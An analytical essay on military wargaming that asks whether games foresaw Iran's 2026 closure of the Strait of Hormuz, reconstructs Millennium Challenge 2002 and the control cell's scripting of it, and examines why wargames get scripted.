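| The regime would survive the loss of its leaders | It did, under Khamenei's son |

The mistake about mines mattered because other beliefs depended on it. A mine can sink any country's tanker, so officials who expected a minefield could also believe that Iran would never close the strait, because doing so would cut off its own trade. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had called closure "economic suicide" in June 2025. But missiles and drones can be aimed at some ships and not others, and Iranian oil kept flowing for weeks, until Trump blockaded Iran's shipping in April. At a Senate hearing in 2025, Admiral Brad Cooper, who later led American forces in the region, discussed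 mine warfare and minesweeping but not drones, and suggested that the military could deal with a closure in "weeks and months".

The Inquirer attributes the assumption about mines to Pentagon planning, and it isn't clear how many of the games shared it. In any that did, players correctly foresaw that Iran would act but missed the method that made its action sustainable.

The White House denies that it was caught unprepared. Its spokesperson Olivia Wales said that "the entire administration was prepared for any action taken by the Iranian regime", and that Trump had known Iran would try to stop shipping and had destroyed numerous mines and more than 40 mine-laying vessels. Her statement answers the charge that nobody had thought about the strait, but the preparations it describes were against mines. Those attacks may be one reason Iran laid so few mines. If so, Blue's plan worked against the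 response Blue expected, and Red switched to another.

### How much credit the games deserve

Planners could have predicted without a game that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz. Iran had been threatening to do so for two decades, and in mid-February 2026 its Revolutionary Guard held a drill called "Smart Control of the Strait of Hormuz". Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, states that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told Trump days before the attack that Iran would probably move to close the strait and strike American forces, and that killing its leader could produce a harder-line government.

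The players' naming of the closure is only weak evidence that games add any foresight. If analysts who had never played a game would have named it nine times in ten, and experienced players every time, then the players' success multiplies the odds that games add foresight by 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A game whose players had predicted the combination of drones, tolls and free passage for Chinese ships would be much stronger evidence, because few people expected it.

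Some groups considered a closure of the strait and wrongly left it out of their planning. In 2007 experts planning an oil-crisis exercise for SAFE, an American energy-security organisation, discussed a complete closure, and one of them, Sam Ori, recalls that "the idea was laughed out of the room". A task force of countries in the International Energy Agency, which coordinates emergency oil stocks, left it out again in 2022, partly because it had never happened and partly because nothing the agency could do would have been enough. Axios' *A closed Strait of Hormuz was once unthinkable* reports both episodes, along with the agency's reply that it had long considered the risk in its emergency planning. Landon Derentz, who sat on the 2022 task force, told Axios that military planners had modelled fighting around the strait extensively, but usually apart from the energy planners and economists.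 Some planners were therefore treating closure as the obvious opening move while others thought it too far-fetched to include in an exercise.

A game at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, did include a blockade. In *If Iran Provokes an Energy Crisis*, Carafano, Beach and colleagues (2007) had Iran mine the strait after American air strikes on its nuclear sites. They assumed Iran could block all traffic for a week at most. In the worst case, their economic model projected oil at $150 a barrel and about a million lost jobs. Three teams, playing the White House, federal agencies and industry, then recommended sending warships, releasing oil reserves and loosening regulations. With these measures in the model, oil peaked at $75 a barrel and almost all the economic damage disappeared.

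The improvement came largely from the players' assumption that American and allied forces would halve Iran's obstruction within a month, cut it by three-quarters within three months and end it in nine. No team played Iran. The model produced precise forecasts of prices and jobs from these optimistic assumptions, and the report concluded that the exercise suggested an American response "might be effective". Three months into the real closure, despite a far larger use of force, traffic was still down by more than 90 percent.

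### The aluminium game

A smaller exercise did better. In July 2025, about 80 officials and industry executives spent two days in Washington examining how American aluminium supplies would hold up in a big war. *Pentagon war game exposed a critical U.S. aluminum risk* (Li, 2026) describes a scenario in which a large, unnamed conflict in 2027 cut off imports, along with a second blow such as a cyberattack that knocked out a smelter. Players had budgets of $1 billion to $12 billion and cards listing possible actions and their costs, and they stuck their choices on a timeline on the wall.

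The exercise revealed a dependence on high-purity aluminium, which goes into fighter jets and armoured vehicles. The only large American producer had closed in 2022, and about 90 percent of imports came from the United Arab Emirates. Participants recommended a national stockpile and new domestic production. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged big aluminium plants in the Emirates and Bahrain, and the price of aluminium rose to a four-year high.

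The game's finding was a fact about factories that anyone could check against trade figures. It held whether a war in the Gulf or some other conflict closed the sea lanes. The game did not predict the Iran war, and nobody in it had to decide what Iran would do. The warning changed little in the seven months before the war. The Pentagon's purchasing agency had asked for bids to supply the metal from an American source, but later withdrew the request without giving a reason. The harm has been limited so far. The market is tight but not in true shortage, and Eugene Gholz, a former Pentagon adviser on industry, told Li that the government could get the metal if it paid more.

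### A war that is not over

Any comparison between the games and this war needs a date, because the situation kept changing. By mid-June 2026 the two countries had agreed a ceasefire, and India TV News' *Iran signals greater control over Strait of Hormuz, asks ships to register* (2026) reported that the strait was open again. But by late August Iran was attacking commercial ships, and Ynet put the dead in combat-related operations at about 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described talks as stalled on 23 November, with both sides still exchanging strikes at a lower intensity than in the spring.

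On 4 December, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*, a senior Iranian official called his government's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. The United States was blockading Iranian ports and had turned back 163 vessels. It also said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships, carrying some 2 billion barrels of oil, out of the Gulf in recent months. In the previous week, American forces had destroyed two sea drones that were trying to lay mines. Iran claims almost daily that tankers are hitting mines, while the Americans insist that the channel is clear. Planners' expectation of a mine war, which looked badly wrong in May, now looks somewhat less so.

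### Did Millennium Challenge foresee it?

Many commentators say the Pentagon had already lost the war with Iran in a wargame, Millennium Challenge 2002. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the game's Red force in the Persian Gulf and sank sixteen American warships, which the control cell then restored. *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* (Just Security, 2026), by the political scientist Jason Abbott, makes the fullest case that the exercise predicted the war.

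Abbott's best comparison is about command. Van Riper kept off the radio, used couriers and let his units act without orders. In 2026 the Revolutionary Guard's 31 provincial commands had advance authority to launch weapons, and they kept fighting after Israeli and American strikes had killed most of the senior leadership. Abbott also notes that Red's government survived in 2002, even after the control cell had tilted the rules against it, and that Iran's has survived so far. These parallels are real, but they aren't specific to the exercise. Any weaker country that expects American bombing has reason to build forces that can fight without headquarters, and Abbott traces Iran's methods to its war with Iraq in the 1980s.

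The most famous part of the exercise has no counterpart in the war. Red won mainly by a surprise attack on the American fleet, as the Iran Times (2022) observed, but in 2026 the United States and Israel struck first. Jackson credits American ships with a near-perfect record of intercepting missiles, drones and small boats. *Who Is Winning the Iran War?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that early in the war the US military claimed to have sunk over 90 percent of Iran's navy, but traffic through the strait had stopped anyway.

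Jackson attributes the closure of the strait to shipowners and insurers. Even if a destroyer shoots down ninety-nine missiles, an insurer sets its price by the one that might get through and by how long the danger looks likely to last, so a continuing bombing campaign can itself keep the price up. An umpire counting ships and missiles would have given Blue the victory in every round while the strait stayed shut. Millennium Challenge was designed to test ideas about fast, networked warfare, and the surprise was how vulnerable warships were. The U.S. Naval Institute noted at the time that the game was set in Iran but that the enemy regime apparently behaved more like Iraq's.

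Others have used the same exercise to argue the opposite. Early in the war, Bullock, a retired colonel who had worked at the US headquarters for the Middle East, wrote in *America Lost An Infamous Wargame To Iran. That's Why We're Winning Now* that planners had spent two decades preparing answers to Van Riper. They kept carriers further from the coast, stopped giving enemies a day's notice and bought better defences against missiles and small boats. He judged that Iran's attacks, including the closure of the strait, were "being decisively defeated". He was wrong about the strait but may well be right about the fleet. If he is, nobody can use the war to grade the exercise, because the changes planners made in response would have prevented what it warned of.

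### What a match is worth

People remember wargames that turned out right, especially those that somebody important ignored. Hardly anyone now cites the Heritage game. Commentators also rarely mention a private game, described in the National Security Journal, in which Iran fired more than 100 missiles at an American carrier and killed over 2,000 people on board. The article would probably be famous if such an attack had happened, but so far none has.

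When many games are played, some are likely to resemble the real event by luck. Suppose that governments, universities and think tanks had played 60 games about war with Iran, and that each had a one in twenty chance of resembling the real war in some striking way by luck. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. Nobody knows how many games were actually played, or how many did not resemble the war, because there is no register of them and many are secret. Without those numbers, a list of successes can't give a success rate. The same problem applies to pandemic and hurricane exercises that came before real disasters.

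Hindsight also changes what people think a game showed. Halstead found this in accounts of the games before the First World War, such as the UK Ministry of Defence handbook's claim that the British game of 1905 anticipated the Schlieffen Plan. The organisers had written the German invasion of Belgium into the scenario, so it did not arise from gameplay, and they had it come months into the war with only about seven corps. Halstead cites the historian John Gooch's judgement that the exercise left British planners believing they would have time to spare, an idea that took years to get rid of.

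Writers on wargaming say that a game in April 1914 gave the Russians warning of their defeat that August, when the Germans destroyed a Russian army in East Prussia. In Halstead's reconstruction of the game, the Germans attacked first and came close to beating one of the two Russian armies there. They fell back only after the scenario moved three German corps to France, and the game ended with the Russians starting their invasion. The Russian general staff had staged the game to persuade doubtful commanders that its plan was sound.

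Midway and Sigma show that players can find a real weakness in a plan before anyone carries it out, and that the people in charge may carry it out regardless. Ukraine shows how quickly a game stops being comparable to the real event once the plan changes. In the Iran games, players were right about the broad reply, but planners were wrong about the details that decided how long it could last. These cases are not enough to show that games can predict events. Better evidence would require writing down what each game found and which version of the plan it tested, then sealing the record before the operation, so that unsuccessful games stay on file with successful ones.

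## Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002, which US Joint Forces Command ran from 24 July to 15 August that year, is one of the best-documented wargames. The general who led Red wrote a report on what the organisers had stopped him from doing, and the generals in charge answered him at a press conference. Analysts at the Naval Postgraduate School wrote up the Navy's part, and the command's own staff produced a 752-page final report. These accounts agree on more than the exercise's reputation as a rigged game would suggest.

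Joint Forces Command had the job of working out how the American armed services should fight together in future. Its leading idea was "rapid decisive operations", in which American forces would use superior information to find what an enemy leader most depended on, attack it quickly by military and other means, and end the war in weeks instead of the months it might otherwise take. Congress ordered the command to try such ideas in a large event that combined real troops with computer simulation.

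In *Millennium Challenge 2002*, Myers (2002) gave the hypothesis that he and his colleagues at the command set out to test. It was that three things together would enable the American forces of 2007 to carry out rapid decisive operations "against a determined 2007 enemy". The first was a joint headquarters with a permanent core staff, instead of one that the services put together after a crisis begins. The second was "operational net assessment", a linked body of intelligence about the enemy's politics, economy and armed forces. The third was "effects-based operations", in which the staff would choose actions (such as a bombing raid or pressure on the enemy's bankers) by how they would change the enemy's behaviour. Because the hypothesis specified a determined enemy, the quality of the enemy was part of the test.

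The event cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people, at nine sites with live troops and 17 running simulations. Technicians joined 42 computer models into one simulated battlefield. The command also tested 27 smaller joint projects and 46 single-service projects. General William Kernan, who led the command, told reporters beforehand that he expected some of what he was testing to fail, according to DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*.

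### Free play, promised twice

Kernan personally picked Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, to lead Red. Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), which draws on interviews with most of the senior officials involved, quotes Kernan recommending him as a "devious sort of guy".

Van Riper had played Red for the command a year earlier, in an exercise called Unified Vision. The control cell told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles. Blue's commander had never known where they were, but the control cell had assumed that future American sensors would find them. The command then told Congress that the exercise had supported its concepts. When Van Riper objected, officials promised him that the next one would be "a free play and honest exercise".

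Kernan repeated the promise in public on 18 July 2002, six days before the start. Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008), a blog post that reprints a report from the newspaper Army Times, has his words: "This is free play. The OPFOR has the ability to win here." (The OPFOR, or opposing force, is Red.)

### Red's plan

The game was set in 2007. According to *Fleet Battle Experiment Juliet Final Reconstruction and Analysis Report* (Gallup, Schacher and Jensen, 2003), Country Red lay beside a strait that mattered to the world economy. A faction in the country had seized a neighbour's islands, stopped oil shipments and threatened the region with weapons of mass destruction. Training ranges in the American south-west stood in for Country Red, and Santa Catalina and other islands off Los Angeles stood in for the seized islands. Van Riper played the faction's general, with about 90 people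 on his side. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led about 350 on the Blue side.

Van Riper described what happened next in a secret report dated 12 August 2002, three days before the exercise ended. Nate Jones, a researcher at the National Security Archive (2024), requested its release in 2013 and waited eleven years while five agencies reviewed it. In the partly declassified report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) says that Red's strategy had three elements.

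The first element of the general's strategy was ambiguity. Blue was not supposed to know whether he was a rebel or was secretly acting for his government. The second was "anti-access", making it difficult and dangerous for American forces to reach the region by using mines, missiles and terrorist attacks on the governments that hosted them. The third was asymmetry, the use of weapons and methods that Blue could not answer in kind. Nerve gas was the most important of these, and he also had small boats, pirates and captured freighters.

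He assumed the Americans could intercept anything he transmitted electronically, so he sent his most sensitive messages by courier and had control towers signal aircraft with flashing lights.

The control cell limited this plan before play began. Red had meant to lay mines and fire missiles from merchant ships during the 17 days when Blue's forces were sailing in. The organisers refused because Blue could not revise its effects tasking order, which assigned its missions, during that period, and they wanted the game to start with the order unchanged. Blue's fleet therefore began the game already inside the Gulf. The organisers also barred Red from starting any significant attack between nine in the evening and nine in the morning, because the control cell had too few staff to run the simulation around the clock.

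Van Riper asked to have terrorists shoot down a chartered airliner carrying American troops or supplies. His request was refused because the computer processing Blue's deployment was short of memory and nobody could stop or change the run. Blue, meanwhile, had weapons that the Pentagon did not expect to field until well after 2007, including an airborne laser. Over the whole exercise, its ships fired 67 more anti-missile interceptors than the Navy could have owned.

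### The strike of 27 July

Van Riper soon concluded that Blue would attack no matter what he did. The American government had recently announced a policy of pre-emption. In the game, the United States and its Gulf partners gave him until 10 a.m. on 27 July to meet eight demands, the last of which, Zenko reports, was surrender. Red had twice tried and failed to open talks. Early on the 27th, a second group of American amphibious ships came through the strait. Van Riper wrote that his general "saw no option except to strike Blue first".

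The day before the attack, Van Riper had rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, keeping them over land, and Blue did not react. In the attack, Red overwhelmed the fleet's defences with missiles from shore launchers, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, and with speedboats full of explosives. "The whole thing was over in five, maybe ten minutes," Van Riper told Zenko. Bell admitted that Red had "sunk my damn navy".

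Gary Luck, the retired general who led the control cell, called Kernan with the news. Real paratroopers and Marines were waiting at their bases to make landings that the exercise required, and the landings could not happen without a fleet. Kernan told the control cell to refloat the ships.

The refloating of Blue's fleet is the most notorious event of the exercise and probably the easiest to defend. Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a blog article scornful of Van Riper, points out that an early Red victory followed by a reset is not uncommon in exercises. A staff that loses its fleet on the fourth day will learn more by starting again than by stopping, provided that Red can attack again too. Red could do so for a short time, and Blue used what it had learned from the first attack to repel the ones that followed.

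### How many ships Red sank

Published figures for Blue's losses range from four to nineteen ships. The popular number is sixteen, which TableTap's *Millennium Challenge* breaks down into one carrier, ten cruisers and five amphibious ships. Zenko and Jones both give nineteen, Jones in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, the Washington Post article that announced the declassified report.

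The report gives the most detailed account of the damage. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface ships reviewed the hits the simulation recorded and marked ships as destroyed or out of action. His list included major warships and four amphibious ships. The control cell then ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Ships the officer had marked as out of action returned to play fully operational or with only their speed limited. Van Riper wrote that the control cell based its number on the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue.

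| Who counted | Ships lost | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| TableTap and other popular accounts | 16 | Damage from the attack of 27 July |
| Zenko and Jones | 19 | Damage from the same attack |
| The control cell | 4 | Losses from that attack that it allowed to stand |
| Gallup and colleagues | 8 | Sinkings on the timeline of the Navy's whole experiment, to 5 August |

The counts differ mostly because the two high ones cover what Red's weapons did, while the count of four covers what the organisers accepted. The count of eight includes three destroyers but no carrier, cruiser or amphibious ship, so it too leaves out the losses that the control cell reversed.

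The difference between sixteen and nineteen is harder to explain. A count of ships destroyed will be lower than one that also includes ships out of action, and the expert later took one cruiser, the *Antietam*, off his list. The figure of nineteen has better sources. The breakdown behind sixteen looks doubtful because it includes ten cruisers, more than two carrier groups would normally have together, and Red hit only one carrier group.

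### Why the fleet was so exposed

*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002) is the full transcript of the 17 September press conference. When a reporter asked Kernan what the sinking had taught him, he blamed two faults in the simulation.

The first fault was the ships' position. Real ships taking part off California had to keep to narrow training lanes to avoid obstructing commercial traffic. The software moved the simulated ships to match, which suddenly put a fleet that would normally stay beyond the horizon in plain view of the shore. "That's about the time he attacked," Kernan said. The second fault was in the ships' defences. The Navy's model assumed a war on the open ocean, and when it was switched on among airliners and merchant ships, it began shooting at them, so technicians had to turn that part off.

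If Kernan was right, much of Red's victory was what Rubel calls a game artifact, a result of a defect in the simulation. His explanation is plausible, but the surrounding evidence is mixed. Van Riper's report mentions a related fault that left Blue's ships unable to shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. When the naval expert recounted without the hits from those missiles, only the *Antietam* survived. This is good evidence that the air attack was not decisive, but it doesn't show how many of the other missiles would have got through if the fleet had been further out, with its self-defence systems working.

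The Navy's live forces were a command ship, an amphibious assault ship, two destroyers, two submarines and two fast transports, but no carrier. Kernan's account can therefore cover the carrier only if the software shifted the whole simulated fleet to follow a handful of real ships, which he said it did. Naval Gazing is sympathetic to his explanation but notes that the command's final report never mentions it. Zenko's summary of that report gives another reason for Blue's surprise, that Blue had kept closely to well-known American tactics.

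Naval Gazing also repeats a much harsher claim by the naval analyst Stuart Slade, that Van Riper cheated by making his attacking forces appear from nowhere and that his small boats would have sunk under the weight of their missiles. The blogger finds this slightly less likely than the other explanations and says he cannot settle the matter. The same goes for a complaint that Red's motorcycle couriers delivered messages at the speed of radio.

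Blue had a clue that the strike was coming and didn't act on it, which would have been true even if the software had put the ships in the right place. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's experiments and could watch both sides, told the reporters that he saw the strike coming and wondered why Blue's staff didn't. Operational net assessment was supposed to warn them. "Well, obviously, it failed," he said. Bell had sensed trouble from talking to his subordinate commanders, but his staff's analysis did not support him. Yet according to a mid-July intelligence summary that Van Riper quotes, Red was already practising near-simultaneous missile attacks on a major American ship.

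### After 29 July

Two days after the strike, the exercise's director began sending orders to Van Riper's chief of staff without going through Van Riper. The director said he did this because Blue had not "set conditions" for its landings, which real troops were due to make within hours.

One of the messages reproduced in Van Riper's report, from the afternoon of 29 July, lists Red's air-defence batteries and which of them had their radars on. The plan was for the radars to "illuminate and absorb expected BLUE strikes" overnight. If any batteries survived, the controllers would turn them off in the simulation before the transport aircraft arrived. Zenko writes that Red could not fire at those aircraft, which included the Marines' new V-22s. Van Riper had been looking forward to shooting at the V-22s, because their huge propellers show up on crude radars.

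These orders make other participants' successes hard to interpret. The general in charge of Blue's air forces told Air & Space Forces Magazine that stealth aircraft had been able to "kick down the door" of Red's air defences. They may have partly done so, since the message of 29 July lists two kinds of battery as already destroyed. But nobody can tell how the aircraft would have performed against the rest if Red had been free to keep its radars off.

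When Van Riper complained, Kernan told him, "You are playing out of character." Van Riper told his team to follow the chief of staff. He gave up command six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser.

The two sides disagreed even about why Red could not use chemical weapons. On 29 July Van Riper announced that he would use sarin, a nerve gas, if Blue invaded the mainland. The director refused because this did not fit the personality the command had written for the Red general. Van Riper answered in his report that this personality clearly included a readiness to use gas if Blue invaded. On 1 August the chief of staff asked again, and the organisers said that Blue's response would involve information too highly classified for the exercise. Kernan later gave the reporters a third reason, the shortage of time, while Cash repeated the first. All three reasons may have been true, and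 the document describing the general's character would settle at least the first.

By August the control cell was also making up for things that Blue could not do. On 5 August Blue found that it could not gather enough force to take all four islands it was planning to attack, so the control cell had Red's garrisons on two of them surrender. Blue's sensors could not find the Red general either, so from the same day the organisers supplied his location daily until a raid killed him, as scheduled, on 9 August.

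Van Riper said the control cell also ruled that the bombing of a chemical weapons store had destroyed the weapons completely and hurt nobody. Kernan and Cash told reporters about what sounds like the same strike, and said it would have spread the chemicals among civilians with horrific results. They counted it as a lesson about poor intelligence. If it was the same strike, the analysts learned the lesson even though the ruling kept those results out of the game.

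### The command's case

Van Riper e-mailed his complaints to friends, and somebody passed them to Army Times, which published them on 16 August. Slate quotes him calling the event "almost entirely scripted". Nextgov's *Intercepts* (2002) reported that General Peter Pace, the second most senior officer in the US military, replied that "the money was well spent".

Kernan gave a fuller answer in September, beginning with the difference between an exercise and an experiment. An exercise measures how well troops carry out methods they already know, while an experiment tests new ideas, so its organisers have to make sure that each idea is tried. If Red ends the war in the first week, nobody finds out whether the airborne headquarters works. Kernan thought Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise, but that much of his criticism was valid from the Red team's perspective.

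Kernan also had to consider the real troops taking part. The war in Afghanistan had priority for the transport aircraft, and the experiment had them for 36 hours. Kernan said that in a real war, a commander who found gas on his landing ground would wait for it to clear or land elsewhere. In California he could do neither. Van Riper also knew the timetable, or could guess it ("He knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things"). A real enemy would not have had that advantage, which is the best reason to think that giving Red complete freedom would also have been unrealistic.

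Kernan also said that every exercise has constraints and that he wished he had never used the words "free play". Cash made a similar point about the Army's National Training Center, which he had run. Soldiers in the opposing force there think for themselves, but their commander creates set conditions for the unit in training. Cash distinguished this from a "red team", which attacks the concept itself from the day someone starts writing it. He said he worked hard to make his own concepts fail.

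The command could cite unfavourable results that organisers who cared only about a favourable verdict would be unlikely to report. Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts, the permanent headquarters staff and a group for coordinating with civilian departments, had gone forward as "sort of certified". Effects-based operations needed more work, and the tools for operational net assessment were not ready. Myers wrote that American forces could not yet carry out rapid decisive operations on the scale the command wanted.

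But Kernan also told the reporters, "We did not preconceive anything." His own staff contradicted him in the final report, which the public did not see for about a decade. They wrote that Red's free play was "eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". The scripting, they added, "ensured a blue team operational victory" and prepared the way for the next phase, in which Blue would practise the transition out of combat. Van Riper had written much the same in August 2002, saying the result was fixed no later than 31 July. No one now seriously disputes that the organisers scripted the ending, but people still disagree about whether this was reasonable, whether the sinking of the fleet was realistic, and whether Van Riper played his part as written.

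However, Gallup and colleagues, who were studying naval planning staffs, complained that the organisers had allowed "nearly complete free-play", which kept the researchers from resetting conditions and rerunning events. Red did go on fighting at sea. Blue had to hunt down seven of Red's eight submarines (the other defected), and the researchers' timeline shows American ships sinking on several occasions. Red's freedom apparently varied with the part of the battle, and the controllers were strictest where real troops were about to land.

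### What the results were worth

The first days came closest to a fair fight, though play was still restricted. The ban on early mining and the closed nights hurt Red, while the faults in the simulation, if Kernan described them correctly, hurt Blue. The number of ships lost is therefore a poor estimate of losses in a real battle in the Gulf. The strike was much better evidence of whether Blue would have warning of an attack. The concepts depended on knowing the enemy better than he knew himself, but in their first serious test Blue's staff missed a large attack that Red had rehearsed the day before.

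Kernan said that with simulation alone "you stop, you re-cock", then run the event again until you have the data you need. The organisers would have had a better test if they had put the fleet back over the horizon, repaired the defence model and let Van Riper attack three or four more times. They would then have learned whether his victory depended on the software. The live landings, due on 30 July, left no time for this. Gallup and colleagues similarly thought the Navy should try fewer things at once and do them well.

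After 29 July Blue's victory was not evidence for or against rapid decisive operations, because Red could no longer prevent it. Downes-Martin and colleagues warn against this when they advise organisers to make sure that Blue can lose. The same problem also affected the evidence for particular concepts. Cash's best example of net assessment was Bell's decision, after a struggle, to send special forces against two key people instead of a much larger conventional force. Van Riper describes a raid on a terrorist group that Blue also presented as a success for net assessment. He says the information for it came straight from the control cell, whose staff later worked backwards to tie it to the database. Cash and Van Riper may have had different raids in mind, but the evidence for either would need checking before anyone relied on it.

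Some findings held despite the scripting because they did not depend on Red. In June the Army sent to Afghanistan the headquarters that had been due to lead Blue. With less than two weeks to prepare a replacement, the command sent its core staff of 55 to Bell's corps in Texas, and Kernan said they did in days what had previously taken weeks or months. A communications system costing about $500,000 let Bell direct the landings from an aircraft while in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders. He lost contact for only about 15 minutes, while he moved to a ship. An enemy jamming the signals might have lengthened the outage, but the equipment clearly worked.

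Findings about the quality of planning are less certain. Gallup and colleagues found little connection between what the naval planners ordered and what happened in the simulation, so planners could not tell whether a plan had succeeded. Some planners produced nearly identical plans day after day. The researchers also noted that a ship might sink because the person at the keyboard handled it badly, and they could learn nothing from that about the headquarters they were studying.

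Kernan's defence therefore holds for the tests of the headquarters and the radios, but not for the test of the hypothesis. He said of one raid that whether Bell won mattered less than whether he could plan it in time. Planning speed is sensible to measure, and a scripted enemy may be good enough for that. But the command had set out to learn whether its methods would beat a determined enemy, and after five days it stopped giving Blue a determined enemy to fight.

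Zenko found that most participants thought the game resembled the invasion of Iraq that American planners were preparing that summer. After the game Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, asked Kernan what he had learned from it "that we ought to apply to Iraq". The invasion began in March 2003. Effects-based operations remained official thinking until 2008, when General James Mattis, then head of Joint Forces Command, told the command to stop using both that concept and operational net assessment.

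## Scripted games and the pressures that produce them

Millennium Challenge became notorious because the general playing Red wrote a report on what the controllers had done. Few Red commanders do that, so nobody knows how common scripting is. The Pentagon could not have settled the question from its own files. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal departments for Congress, found in *Defense Analysis* (2023) that wargame records were scattered across systems that did not share data. Most sponsors did not have to file anything in the central repository, and several officials who worked on wargames did not know it existed.

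The remaining evidence comes from insiders. Officials told the auditors that every wargame is to some degree open to bias, for instance when its design makes a foregone conclusion likely. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) includes an essay in which Rubel complained of "routine misuse" of games within the Department of Defense. These people were well placed to know, but they were describing the cases that had bothered them. Their accounts show that scripting is common, though we can't tell from them whether it spoils one game in three or one in thirty.

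### What a script is for

Some scripting is sensible. Captain Michael Hanson taught from 2017 to 2020 at the Marine Corps' desert training base at Twentynine Palms, California, and described its live-fire course in the Marine Corps Gazette (2021). In one event, a unit has to combine mortars, artillery, jets and helicopters while its infantry closes on an objective. In a real battle any one of these weapons might destroy the target, but the instructors don't allow that until the unit has used them all. Marines therefore joke about the "Titanium BMP", an armoured vehicle that survives several direct hits from aircraft. The rule is unrealistic, but without it a unit that destroyed the target with its first mortar round would not practise using the other weapons.

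Murphy (2017) explains in *Wargames & the Scientific Method* why scripting is acceptable in training. A training game is based on the assumption that somebody already knows the right response, and its purpose is to drill the players in that response. A test cannot be based on that assumption, because the sponsor is paying to find out whether Blue's method works.

Time is the other honest reason for a script. Rubel notes that chess lasts until somebody wins, while a military game lasts three days, or perhaps two or three weeks, because players' time is expensive. When a game runs late, the director almost always skips to the next phase, which assumes a series of decisions that no player made. The game then becomes "a sort of story told by the umpires". Rubel thought that reports hardly ever admitted this. Skipping ahead does little harm to students, who still get to practise the last phase,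 but a sponsor testing a plan can no longer trace the result back to the plan.

He proposes letting some games stop unfinished and scheduling later games that start where those stopped. He argues that "garbage on schedule is still garbage", though his approach costs more and fewer questions get answered each year.

### What it costs a test

Controllers who rescue Blue hide the plan's flaws, which are the most useful thing a game can reveal. They also make Blue's wins nearly worthless as evidence that the plan would work.

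Suppose a sound plan wins 80% of games in free play and a bad plan wins 30%. Now suppose the controllers save Blue in four out of every five games it is about to lose.

| | Sound plan wins | Bad plan wins | Chance the plan is sound, after a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free play | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Controllers rescue Blue | 96% | 86% | 53% |

The last column assumes a commander who began by thinking the plan equally likely to be sound or bad. A win in free play gives him good reason to be more confident, but a win in the rescued game leaves his confidence almost unchanged, though the briefing slides may look the same. A loss would lower his confidence to 22% in either game, but he would see one in only 9% of rescued games, compared with 45% of free-play games.

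### Where the pressure comes from

In *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (2014), Downes-Martin, who spent decades designing military games, blames three groups of senior people: the game director's bosses, the senior players and the sponsor. He borrows a list of three conditions found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the researchers thought they already knew the answer, their careers were under pressure, and nobody expected their experiments to be exactly reproducible. He warns that all three may apply to the people with a stake in any wargame on an important question.

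His examples fall short of fraud. In one major game, a senior leader and the sponsor's representative overrode the director and changed the design halfway through. The analysts could no longer compare play before and after the change, and the sponsor lost information he had asked for. In another, a retired three-star officer leading a team of players redesigned the game during play, which damaged the results for the serving four-star officer who had commissioned it. None of these people necessarily wanted a particular answer. They were used to being in charge, and the director did not stop them.

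Officials told GAO that contractors have a financial reason to produce results the sponsor likes, because they want the next contract. One military command had doubts about a game run by an aerospace company because the company may have been using it to recommend systems it sold. Government staff who work for the sponsor have a different motive, which is to avoid embarrassing him.

A sponsor who wants a particular answer can get it without rigging the dice rolls. Rubel describes sponsors who do the planning and evaluation beforehand, under their own control, then invite chosen guests to discuss the results and call the discussion a wargame. He identifies these discussions by checking whether the report describes events, such as battles and decisions, or only what people said.

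Red is often weak for reasons that have little to do with cheating. Major Paul Croom, a Marine intelligence officer, wrote in the Marine Corps Gazette (2019) that units are reluctant to lend their best Marines to play the enemy. The exercise often ignores Red's need for food and fuel, and Red can seldom jam Blue's radios. In many units, the same few intelligence officers write the scenario, help to play the enemy and supply Blue with intelligence. Croom calls the usual opponent a "doomed-from-the-start tactical aid". Officials told GAO that they too struggle to find qualified Red players, and attributed this to the lack of standard training or qualifications for the role.

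Control cells do much of their damage through the "hand wave", wargamers' term for letting something happen without checking that it could. Rubel gives the example of an umpire who assumes that a Marine brigade can join its equipment at sea, though nobody has shown that it can. He accepts hand waves in games about future weapons if somebody keeps a list of what was assumed.

The influence of rank is harder to establish. Published complaints contain little about umpires deliberately ruling for the senior officer, although the admiral who reduced the hits in the Midway games was overruling a junior officer. Players' caution is a more common complaint. Weuve and colleagues note that players often behave differently when officials from their own service are watching, or when they know who will read the report. A captain who would readily sink an admiral's ships in private may hesitate when the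 admiral's staff are in the room.

After play ends, the report can still omit bad news. Weuve and colleagues list several ways this happens, including sponsors rejecting unwelcome conclusions and a hasty first summary becoming the only one. They warn most strongly against writing that a game "validated the concept". In their view, a game raises issues for further study, so that claim is probably wrong even after an honest game.

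### What Marines found when the enemy could win

In spring 2018 the Marine Corps tried a free-play battle during its course at Twentynine Palms. Its commandant, General Robert Neller, later called for a move beyond "scripted" live firing and ordered a five-day battle at the end of the course from autumn 2019. These were field exercises with real troops rather than wargames, but they show what a script can hide. Battalions taking the scripted course used blank ammunition to fight another battalion brought in to play the enemy. When a commander lost his tanks, he generally had to go on without them.

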